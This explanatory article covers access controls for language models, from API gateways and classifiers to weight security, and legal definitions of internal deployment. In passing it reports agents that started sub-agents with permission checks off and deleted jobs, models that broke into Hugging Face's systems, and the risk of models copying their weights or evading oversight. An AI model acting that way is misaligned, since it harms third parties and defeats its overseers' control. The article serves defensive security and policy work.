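# Access controls for language models in internal and external deployment

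## How requests reach a language model and where access can be controlled

Access controls for language models are the rules and mechanisms that determine who may use a model and for what. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text in response to the text it receives. The same model may write code for the engineers who built it and answer questions from strangers over the internet, and its operator has to decide how tightly to restrict access in each case.

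Organisations commonly choose access controls according to who will use the model. They tightly limit who may use a model kept for their own people (internal deployment). When they offer a model to outsiders (external deployment), they issue API keys and use software to monitor its outputs. An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another, and an API key is a secret string sent with each request to link it to an account.

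Published guidance comes close to this rule. *Baseline Security Controls*, a checklist from the American research institute RAND, tells operators of external products to give each application its own API token and watch for misuse, and tells operators of internal systems to restrict the model's interface to authorised users. But the internal list also includes regular monitoring and audits of what passes through that interface, so the checklist separates the two kinds of control less sharply than the rule does.

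The rule is meant to be only as strict as the risk warrants. A control that is too loose lets harm through, while one that is too strict stops useful work and may tempt people to bypass it. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), the RAND guide behind the checklist, also recommends proportional safeguards in layers. Knowing where a layer sits on a request's route and what it can stop there helps in judging whether it is worth having.

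### One request, from sender to answer

When a developer at PayPal, the payments company, asks a model to repair some code, the request first goes to a gateway, a server that passes on only the requests that satisfy PayPal's rules (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026, *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*). In September 2026 the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and handled roughly 200 billion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), across more than 100 models from several companies.

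The gateway first authenticates the request, which means checking which account or person is making it. The developer's program sends a personal access token, a secret string tied to a corporate identity, and the gateway rejects the request if the token fails the check. Commercial providers do the same with API keys. Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a documentation page for outside programmers, lists error 401 for a key that is malformed, revoked or expired. A valid key shows that the sender has the key but does not identify the person using it.

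The next step is authorisation, which means deciding what an authenticated account or person may do, in this case whether the developer may use the requested model. PayPal's gateway looks up the developer's place in the company's reporting chain and compares it with the rules for that model. If the developer isn't permitted to use it, the gateway returns the same "not found" message as for a misspelt model name, so nobody can discover a restricted model by guessing names. The true reason goes into a log that only the operators see. Anthropic documents a more explicit reply, error 403, for a key that lacks permission to use the requested resource. This is easier for programmers to understand, but it may also confirm to someone guessing names that the resource exists.

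Once the developer has permission, the gateway fetches a second credential, which the model's supplier requires. The developer never sees this credential, so a leak of the developer's configuration file cannot expose it. The supplier then runs its own checks on the credential. If a company buys its models from a supplier, an employee's request can therefore go through two sets of access checks, one run by the employer and one by the supplier. This is one reason "internal" and "external" need careful definition.

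A usage limit caps how much an account may send or spend. PayPal sets budgets by model or family of models, so a developer who has used up the allowance for an expensive model can switch to a cheaper one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of four commercial providers and found such limits at all of them. Anthropic's lowest paid tier, for instance, allowed 50 requests a minute and its fourth tier 4,000. Providers use these caps for billing and for rationing computing capacity, but the caps also slow abuse, including attempts to train a copycat model on large numbers of the original's answers. Because the caps don't restrict content, they don't stop a single harmful request.

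Input classifiers check the content of requests. A classifier is a model that labels a text or an action, for example as harmful or harmless. It can be quite simple to build. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, gives the example of an ordinary language model instructed to say whether a text contains harmful content. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026), a design for companies that run models on IBM servers, describes another kind of input check, a validation service behind the gateway. The service searches each query for signs of prompt injection (text with hidden instructions meant to take control of the model), rejects over-long inputs and masks account numbers. PayPal's equivalent looks for personal and payment data in uses where the data is sensitive enough to require it.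 It can block the request, black out the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and restore the originals when the answer returns, so the supplier never receives the details that the check catches.

When the request reaches the model, the model can also refuse it. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, and this training works without any other controls around the model. However, users can often get past it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps that look harmless, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. This is a major reason to check the model's answer as well.

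An output classifier examines the answer before the user gets it. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes a filter called Guard that runs separate checks on every request and every answer. Answers usually appear on the screen while the model is still producing them, so a filter cannot check the whole answer before the user sees the first part. Guard therefore holds back each sentence until it is complete, checks it and then releases it. A sentence that looks harmless by itself may still be part of a harmful answer. When a filter finds a problem, the operator can block or alter the answer, end the session, pass the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, report it to the police.

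Either the provider or the customer may control the filter. Ansari found that Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers, while Google lets customers adjust the thresholds for four categories of harm but not change other filters, such as the one for child abuse material. OpenAI offers a free classifier that the customer's own program has to call. "Automated monitoring of outputs" can therefore refer to a safeguard that the provider imposes or to one that runs only if the customer sets it up.

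The last stage is logging. PayPal aims to write one usage record for each request, with the caller, the model, the number of tokens and the cost, and it writes the record even if the developer disconnects halfway through the answer. This record is enough to bill a department or notice that an account has suddenly become very busy, but it doesn't include what the developer asked. To see that, an operator must keep the text itself. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though customers can obtain arrangements that exclude their content. A log can't block a request as it happens, but it lets investigators find patterns that the live filters missed, while reducing the privacy of everyone whose conversations it holds.

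Any of these steps can fail, and someone has to decide in advance what happens then. At PayPal, access and data-protection checks "fail closed", meaning that a request is blocked if the check cannot run. Traffic measurement "fails open", so a fault in it does not interrupt anyone's work. This choice matters as much as the checks themselves, because an access check that fails open gives no protection during an outage.

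The steps also differ in the time and resources they require. In a benchmark against a simulated model, PayPal's core route added a median delay of 4 milliseconds. Classifiers that are themselves language models use computing power and time on every text they process. Keys and permission checks are therefore practical for almost any deployment. Classifiers and human review are the main steps where an operator has to ask whether the risk justifies the resources.

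These controls restrict people who can alter the route much less than people who only send requests along it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes external access as "tiered, metered, and logged", and points out that staff at an AI company can sometimes rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to other systems.

### Agents and tools

In tool use, the software around the model treats part of the model's output as a command rather than as text for a person to read. It carries out the command, such as searching, editing a file or running a program, and feeds the result back to the model as new input. An agent is a model set up to work on a task by repeating this cycle, with little or no human involvement between steps. One instruction from the developer at PayPal might set off dozens of requests, all under the same credential.

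When a model uses tools, access can also be controlled between its output and the resulting action. Software can check each command against a list of permitted ones or hold it until a person approves. It can also run the command in a sandbox, an environment with little or no access to networks and files. PayPal's gateway controls which models a program may call, and a companion system controls which tools it may access.

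For an agent, a permission system may well matter more than the output classifier. A command to delete a folder contains no offensive or dangerous language, and whether it does harm depends on which folder it is and whether the agent has permission to delete it. A classifier that sees only the text has little information for judging the command, but a permission system can refuse the deletion without assessing the agent's goal.

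### Model weights and hosted access

Every control described above, except the model's trained refusals, is in software around the model. The model is a file of numbers called weights, which training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* treats weights as the core intellectual property of an AI system and warns that a thief could use them to replicate the model or prepare targeted attacks on it.

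With hosted access, the model's weights stay on servers that the provider controls, and users send requests and receive answers. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, defines this kind of release as one where users never possess the model, which lets the provider restrict access and monitor use. The alternative is to release the weights for others to download.

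Once a provider releases a model's weights, anyone who runs a downloaded copy can do so without the provider's key, usage limits, classifiers or logging. The copy keeps the model's trained refusals, but further training on as few as several dozen harmful examples can undo them, according to research that the Frontier Model Forum cites. The provider also cannot recall the file once other people have copied it. Theft of the weights has the same consequences as release.

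Whoever runs a downloaded copy of a model can still control access to it. PayPal runs several open-weight models on its own machines and puts them behind the same gateway as the models it buys, so employees who use them go through the same credential and permission checks. A careful company can govern a downloaded model as strictly as a hosted one, but the original developer no longer has any way to make a careless or hostile user do the same.

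### The origin of structured access

The case for keeping models behind an interface developed while AI researchers were debating which models, code and findings to publish. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that this question was too narrow. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

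Shevlane's argument starts from the weakness of partial disclosure. Microsoft researchers had published a chatbot called DialoGPT but left out the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could not run the chatbot unless they found substitute code online, and then they had full use of it. Shevlane concluded that no amount of information lets people do only good things with a model. Information also spreads beyond its first recipients, and its owner cannot take it back, which is a serious problem when nobody can predict how people will use a new technology.

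Hosting addresses both difficulties. The developer can see how people use the model, block those who break the rules, change the rules as it gains experience, and withdraw a capability that proves dangerous. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI sorted proposed uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned, such as spam, and those it would judge case by case. Shevlane also looked at ways of protecting models that run on users' own machines, such as encrypting the weights or making the model fail if anyone alters it, but thought these would be harder to make work than hosting.

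He himself raised the obvious objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that host the models, which have a commercial interest in their own decisions. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that making a technology freely available does not necessarily help the weak, since employees gain little when software for monitoring them is available to everyone. The first reply depends on institutions that somebody would have to build. The second seems right about surveillance tools but less obviously right about a general-purpose assistant. Meanwhile, commercial APIs have made the technical side of his proposal normal. According to documentation that Ansari collected in May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all tied requests to accounts, set access by customer, capped usage and offered some form of output filtering.

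## What counts as internal and external deployment

Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access and use only within the organisation that developed it. External deployment makes the system available to customers or the public. Both come after development, when engineers are still building the system and nobody yet relies on it for work. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, uses almost the same definition of internal deployment in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025).

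Here, an AI system means a model together with the software, tools and permissions around it, so one model can be part of several systems. "Internal" means internal to the developer unless the context points to another organisation. "Internal deployment" can also refer more loosely to any organisation's use of a model that it reserves for its own staff, whoever built the model.

Kwon and Casper compare internal and external deployment along three dimensions. One is system configuration, which covers the safeguards and tools that surround the model. Customers typically get a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with content filters and usage restrictions. Staff may get the same model with fewer filters and permissions no customer has, such as reading the company's private code, changing experimental code or starting a training run.

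Access patterns concern how much of the system a user can access. Customers can do only what their interface permits, while employees who can rewrite the system's standing instructions could direct it towards a harmful goal, either deliberately or through carelessness. The user may also be another program. In some internal set-ups, one AI system decides which others to call, with little human oversight, and Kwon and Casper warn that such combinations may behave in ways that no single system does alone.

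Applications are the jobs the organisation gives the model. An external service is usually kept separate from the developer's own data and machines. Inside the company, the same model may analyse detailed records of customer behaviour or help build the next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company's model, Claude, already plays a very active part in designing its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had earlier described similar differences as "privileged access" and "privileged application".

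The definition doesn't require any of these differences between internal and external deployment. A company can give its staff the fully safeguarded public version, and a customer can let an externally deployed agent change files on the customer's own servers.

### Why internal versions have fewer safeguards and more privileges

A developer accepts risks from its employees that it would not accept from anonymous customers, partly because it knows who its employees are and controls the machines they work on. Accepting these risks lets it give employees a model that refuses fewer legitimate requests.

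Some research also requires models without the usual safeguards. A helpful-only model is a version that developers have trained or configured to comply with requests that the public version would refuse. Researchers use it to measure what a model can do if someone gets past its refusals. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Anthropic tested how much a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos Preview helped people with virology protocols, compared with people who used an older model or no model. If the participants had used a version that refused such questions, the trial would have measured the refusals as much as the model's knowledge.

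A model needs the extra privileges to do its work. It cannot automate AI research without access to the company's code and training infrastructure, and enough computing power to run experiments.

Staff at AI companies tend to get the most capable models before the public does. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. Delaney and colleagues think these periods of internal use have since become shorter, but expect companies to grow more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too.

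Trustworthy employees are less likely to misuse a model, but they offer little protection against harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative if it can act before anyone looks at what it is doing. Delaney and colleagues treat such actions as a separate danger from misuse.

### A definition based on tasks

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) define an internally deployed model as one that performs privileged tasks inside an AI company. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the company's research, development or operating infrastructure, such as writing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the systems on which models run. Charnock and colleagues object to limiting the term to models used "exclusively" inside the company. They argue that for most purposes it doesn't matter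 whether outsiders can use the same model, because the public has the same interest in how much autonomy the model has inside the company. They prefer to call a model that only its developer can access "unreleased".

Anthropic sells a programming tool called Claude Code and can also connect the tool to its own private code. It would be odd if that use stopped being internal because Anthropic also sells the tool. Kwon and Casper's definition can partly handle this case because it applies to systems, and the version connected to Anthropic's private code is a separate system that customers cannot reach.

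A definition based on Charnock and colleagues' list of tasks also excludes using a model to analyse customers' private behaviour for the company's benefit, which Kwon and Casper count among the most serious internal uses. Delaney and colleagues take a middle course, defining "internal use" to cover unreleased models, and also released models that staff use with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker filters.

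The natural starting point for choosing access controls is who can reach the model, because that is what the controls restrict. The model's task also affects how much harm a failure could do.

### Six hard cases

"Internal" can describe the people who use a model, the machines that hold it, or the effects of what it does. When an engineer asks a model on the company's servers to tidy up some code, all three are inside the company. The table below describes, from the developer's point of view, six cases in which some of the three are internal and others are external.

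| Case | Users | Machines | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor with a staff login | Inside by login, outside by employer | Inside | Mostly inside |
| An outside evaluator using an unreleased model | Outside | Usually inside | Mostly confined to the tests |
| A company whose staff use the model through an API | Outside | Inside | Mostly at the customer |
| An internal model whose output feeds a public product | Inside | Inside | Outside |
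| Weights hosted on a customer's machines | Outside | Outside | Wherever the customer uses the model |
| An internal agent that can reach the internet | Inside | Inside | Possibly anywhere |

Contractors count as insiders for access control because their requests take the same route as employees' requests and carry the same permissions. Delaney and colleagues also group contractors with employees when they discuss insider threats. A contractor's formal employer still matters, because the developer may know less about how another firm vetted the person and can't learn this from a valid staff login.

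METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. If "exclusively" is taken literally in the definition of internal deployment, GPT-5 would have stopped being internally deployed on the day METR's access began, although nothing had changed for OpenAI's staff. It makes more sense to say that OpenAI was deploying GPT-5 internally to its staff and externally to METR at the same time, on different terms.

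The same reasoning applies when a company's staff use another firm's model. When PayPal's developers use an outside model, for example, the deployment is internal for PayPal and external for the supplier. The supplier controls the weights and the model's training, while PayPal knows which employee is asking and what that employee may see. Mondaq's *Enforcement And Transparency Obligations Under The EU AI Act* explains that European law calls a developer that places an AI system on the market a "provider", and may call a company that introduces an AI tool for its employees a "deployer".

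When an internal model feeds a public product, the people it affects may never send it a request. Elon Musk has written that Grok, a model from his company xAI, will read every post on the social network X to match users with content. Requiring a login or key for Grok cannot protect these users, because Grok arranges their feeds without their logging in to it. A model that writes training data also affects the public indirectly, but more slowly, through the next model trained on that data.

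Hosting the weights on a customer's machines makes the deployment external, even if the customer is a single company that never shares them. If that company keeps the model for its own staff, the deployment is also internal to the customer. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the European Commission's examples of placing a model on the EU market include copying it onto a customer's infrastructure.

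An internal agent with internet access counts as internal deployment, but it can affect people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that a model reserved for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Restricting which staff can log in does little to prevent this kind of harm.

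The three senses of "internal" affect different controls. The logins and permissions the operator needs depend on who the users are. The location of the weights determines whether the developer can still change a filter or withdraw access. The possible effects of the model's actions determine how tightly to limit and watch them.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties on companies that place an AI system or model on the market or put a system into service. Putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a developer that starts using its own system in the EU may have duties even if it sells nothing. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) sets out four readings of the Act's scope that cover internal deployment and tests them against the Act's exemptions.

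One exemption covers AI systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper, drawing on Pistillo, think it is meant for systems such as a deliberately flawed model built to study safety problems, and that it should not cover a model that speeds up work on the company's next commercial product. A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. This is unlikely to help a company whose staff already rely on the system every day, because the system is already in service.

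The Act's coverage of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, is less clear. Its scope clause mentions them only in connection with placing on the market, and a model that stays in-house never reaches a market in the ordinary sense. However, Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in real use, since staff normally access a model through a system with tools and connections.

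Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a law firm's guide, draws nearly the opposite answer from the same recital. It says that a model a company uses only internally is generally outside the Act, unless the model is essential for providing a product or service or affects the rights of individuals. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a provider's duties extend to internal processes that meet either condition.

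Much therefore depends on what counts as essential. A model that ranks posts is clearly essential to a social network that depends on the ranking. A coding agent that only the developer's researchers use is harder to classify. Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. A regulator could argue that a company this dependent on a model cannot provide its products without it. The company could reply that its engineers wrote the code themselves until recently and could do so again. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper described key boundaries of the Act as untested. In September, Andrš still wrote only that unreleased models "may" fall under it.

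The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains more detailed commitments for companies that sign it. Delaney and colleagues note that the Code's definition of "use" includes the signatory's own use. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories must consider whether a model could automate AI research. They must also guard against insider threats, including a model's attempts to copy out its own weights, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

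The Code also requires signatories to describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But this description is part of a detailed report that is due when a company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper observe that if a model never leaves the company, regulators mainly receive the company's high-level safety framework and learn little about what the model itself can do.

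The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Parliament's research service updated this timeline in October 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments came into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that they postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left the core requirements unchanged.

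The postponed duties affect ordinary employers as well as AI companies. The high-risk list includes employment and worker management, so a recruitment tool may be high-risk even if only the HR department can log in to it. The rules for these uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

### State laws in the United States

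California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define deployment more simply, as making a frontier model available to a third party. Frontier models are the most powerful general-purpose models, and SB 53 identifies them by training computation, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, so this duty depends on third-party access.

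Separate provisions cover internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from such use, including the risk that a model bypasses the company's oversight. They must review their safeguards when they decide to deploy a model or to use it "extensively" internally. They must send the state confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and say in any incident report whether the incident involved internal use.

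California's law allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York's allows 72 hours, though both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services and renew the registration every two years. New York's law lacks California's protections for certain employees who report dangers.

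SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). In July 2026, Transformer described Illinois's SB 315 as recently signed. That law also addresses internal use and will require audits by outside firms from January 2028.

Neither California nor New York defines "extensively". A company might give a new model to ten researchers, later to a hundred, and then connect it to its main code, without anyone deciding to deploy it. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin once the company relies on the model's work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs it with reduced safeguards. Regulators would mostly have to trust the company's account of these things. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to check, but how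 much a model is used doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is.

A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines deployment as releasing a system or providing access to it outside the developer's custody. The bill would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request even if they have deployed nothing, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would not affect a system that stays in-house. The federal definition depends mainly on who holds the system, while California's depends on who may use it and the EU's test for internal processes depends on whom the model affects. A model that ranks posts on a social network, for example, could count as placed on the market in the EU without counting as deployed in California.

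### Disclosure without a minimum standard

The state laws require companies to explain how they manage internal use but set no standard for how well they must do it. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that there is "nothing requiring those safety practices to meet any minimum bar for quality". Delaney and colleagues make the same observation about California and New York. The audits in Illinois will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company with a poor plan could pass. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also address risky internal uses of advanced models.

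Oversight of the disclosures is limited too. California's quarterly summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, where a single AI Science Advisor reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but legislators dropped that requirement after companies opposed it. Companies must comply with the plans they describe, as Delaney and colleagues note, so Transformer somewhat overstates the case when it calls the resulting oversight "strictly voluntary". But a company can limit this obligation by promising little in its plan.

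The threshold for reporting incidents is also high. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, believed that the break-in at Hugging Face would not have been reportable under any of the three state laws.

Legislators have reasons to hesitate before setting a fixed standard. Companies often learn about a model by using it for real work, so a rule that covers all such use could hamper legitimate research. But a broad exemption for research could let a company call almost anything an experiment. Regulators would also need access to trade secrets to judge whether a company met the standard. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already inspect confidential information, so the secrecy problem looks solvable, though solving it would take money and skilled staff. They also propose applying the security and safety requirements for external deployment to comparable internal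 systems, which is a more direct remedy than disclosure.

### Proposals for reporting internal use

The case for disclosure is that outsiders can otherwise find out little about internal models. Users complain about a public product, independent researchers test it and journalists write about it. An internal model usually gets none of this attention unless it causes harm or an employee speaks up.

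Charnock and colleagues also expect disclosure to improve companies' practices. They cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. His work is better evidence for giving experts access than for publishing reports, since he found the vulnerabilities by testing the system himself.

They sort the information that companies should disclose into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and pick out four questions as the most important:

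- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the public models?
- What safeguards do the internal models have?
- What share of the changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The question about human review calls for a number, which makes it hard to answer with generalities.

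Delaney and colleagues would require a company to report any internal system that is riskier than everything it has released. A system might be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes its aims harder to check. The company would then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

The safety case would cover means, motive and opportunity, both for the model and for employees who might misuse it. Means are the abilities needed to cause harm, particularly without being noticed. Motive is the inclination to cause it. Opportunity depends on permissions, monitoring and other controls, so the company would report here how many people have each level of access. Delaney and colleagues expect that arguments that a model lacks the means will weaken as models improve. They consider arguments based on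 access controls strongest when the company regularly tests its controls by attacking them.

If a change undermines the safety case, the company would report within 14 days. Otherwise, it would report every three months, which would also catch small changes that add up. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar schedule, with a report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

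The two proposals are harder to reconcile on acceptable risk. Delaney and colleagues would have companies show that an internal deployment adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. Charnock and colleagues worry that companies will excuse weak governance by pointing to competitors with even weaker governance. Comparison with public tools makes sense when the danger is an employee who could do the same harm with one of them. It makes much less sense for an agent with permission to change the company's training code, because a publicly available model doesn't have that permission.

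Disclosure has its own risks. A detailed description of access controls can help someone evade them, so Delaney and colleagues propose putting information about insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators. If a company disclosed how much computing power it devotes to internal research, its competitors might speed up. Companies might also examine their own practices less closely if they had to report what they found. Charnock and colleagues recommend short public summaries, with fuller reports to regulators and trusted outsiders. This protects secrets but does less to reassure a company about unflattering findings, since the regulator may still object to them.

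Reports are also hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot confirm a report without access to the models and their infrastructure, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. This deters companies only if someone can eventually check the record against the facts, which for an unreleased model may take a whistleblower or an accident. Giving independent evaluators access is more promising. In May 2026 METR published the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across several companies, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given it access to their most capable internal models, which SB 53 did not require.

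## Access controls for internal use

A company with strict internal controls gives staff only the access their work requires and makes that access hard to steal, misuse or keep after the work is over. Most of the tools for this existed before language models.

The controls address four threats, and a control that stops one may not stop another. A careless employee may paste a password into a shared document or give an agent more permissions than it needs. A malicious insider deliberately misuses legitimate access. An intruder with stolen credentials can pass as an employee in any system that checks only passwords. An agent may exceed its task while using the permissions of an employee who meant no harm.

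### Using a model, changing it and reading its weights

Access to a model can mean permission to send it requests, to change its configuration or safeguards, or to read its weights. Each needs its own rules because each allows a different amount of damage.

A person who only has permission to use a model remains subject to the limits and logging on its interface. Staff who write code or documents with the model need no further access, so a company can grant this permission fairly widely.

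Anyone who changes a model's configuration affects everyone who uses that version. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts their number at roughly 50,000. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that month, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they flagged, so no reviewer saw the traffic they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. A second person should approve any change to a safeguard, and the change should be recorded in a system that it cannot turn off.

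Permission to read the weights is the most serious permission, because the company cannot recall a copied file. Few staff need it, since they can use a model without reading its weights. RAND recommends restricting access to weights by role, encrypting them in storage and in transit, and keeping them on secure servers instead of staff laptops. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless, but it doesn't stop someone whose account can decrypt the weights from copying them.

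### Individual accounts, hardware keys and roles

Most other controls depend on individual accounts. If ten engineers share a password, the log shows only that one of the ten made a request. The company can't cut off one engineer without changing the password for the other nine, and the shared account needs every permission that any of them needs.

Programs need their own accounts for the same reasons. *AI Behind Closed Doors* mentions treating an AI system as a "principal", an account holder with its own identity and permissions. An agent can then have far fewer permissions than the engineer who started it, and its actions can be logged separately from the engineer's.

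Attackers can trick an employee into typing a password into a fake login page. A hardware security key, a small device that the employee plugs in or taps, completes a login only at the web address the company registered it for, so a fake page gets nothing an attacker can use to log in. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists these keys among ten controls that protect its model weights. Systems that hold the weights also accept logins only from approved company devices. Together these controls make remote intrusion difficult, but they do nothing to stop an insider who logs in with her own key, and little to stop an agent that starts work after she has logged in.

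After the system authenticates a user, the user's role determines what they may do. A role is a set of permissions attached to a job, such as evaluation researcher or product designer. Under the principle of least privilege, each role includes only the permissions the job requires. This limits the harm from all four threats, because people can't lose, misuse or exceed permissions they never had. Maintaining least privilege takes constant work, because people keep their old permissions when they change teams, and busy managers find it easier to grant a broad role than to work out which narrow one would be enough.

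Broad permissions are especially risky for agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes it was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. A credential that let each agent delete only the jobs it had started would have protected the other jobs, whatever caused the error.

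Someone also has to write the access rules for each role. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examined developers' published safety frameworks and found that they describe the systems that enforce access rules at length but don't name who writes the rules. The frameworks also name an authority who can widen a deployment but none who can narrow it. The paper stresses that companies may have people who do these jobs without saying so. If they don't, exceptions can accumulate until a role allows far more than anyone intended, because reviewers look at one change at a time.

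### Time limits and second approvals

Access should also expire. Anthropic makes people with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, so an intruder who steals a live session can't use it for long. The underlying permission needs an end date too, or an employee can keep logging in for years after the project has finished. Permission that lasts until someone removes it is called standing access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

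In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. The key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview and other models for roughly two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. A key that expired after a day would have shortened the exposure, unless the contractors could have used the same flaw to get the next key.

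Requiring more than one person to approve access mainly guards against malicious insiders. At Anthropic, a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or a colleague who doesn't look closely. The rule also hinders an intruder who has taken over a single account. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests borrowing from the dual-control systems that protect nuclear weapons.

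A colleague who approves everything gives no protection. Anthropic found a similar problem when its staff reviewed commands proposed by a coding agent. It judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop paying attention. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking. Requests to read model weights ought to be much rarer, so the second person has a better chance of staying alert, unless the company requires two approvals for everything.

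### Networks, outgoing data and permitted programs

Network segmentation divides a company's systems into zones and restricts traffic between them. An intruder who takes over a computer in the marketing department can't reach the servers that hold the weights just by moving from one machine to the next. Anthropic also rejects sensitive operations that come from outside approved parts of its network, even if the request carries a valid credential. To use a stolen credential for these operations, a thief has to work inside the company's network, where the security team may spot him.

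Limits on outgoing data, often called egress limits, make a large model's weights slow to steal. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". Copying two terabytes takes under half an hour at 10 gigabits per second but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, so a slow connection gives the security team much more time to notice the transfer. Because the file is the same size whoever sends it, the limit slows insiders, intruders and agents equally.

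Limiting the speed of outgoing traffic does not protect a secret short enough to fit in an email, such as a new training method, or stop an agent from sending a short, harmful command to someone else's server. To address these risks, a company also has to restrict where traffic can go. By August 2026, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

Agents need the same approach. Anthropic described in a May 2026 engineering post how it uses sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers separate from the real one) and limits on outgoing network traffic to restrict what an agent can do, instead of supervising what it does. The company put more engineering effort into these restrictions than into its other defences for agents, but many of its most surprising security failures still occurred in them.

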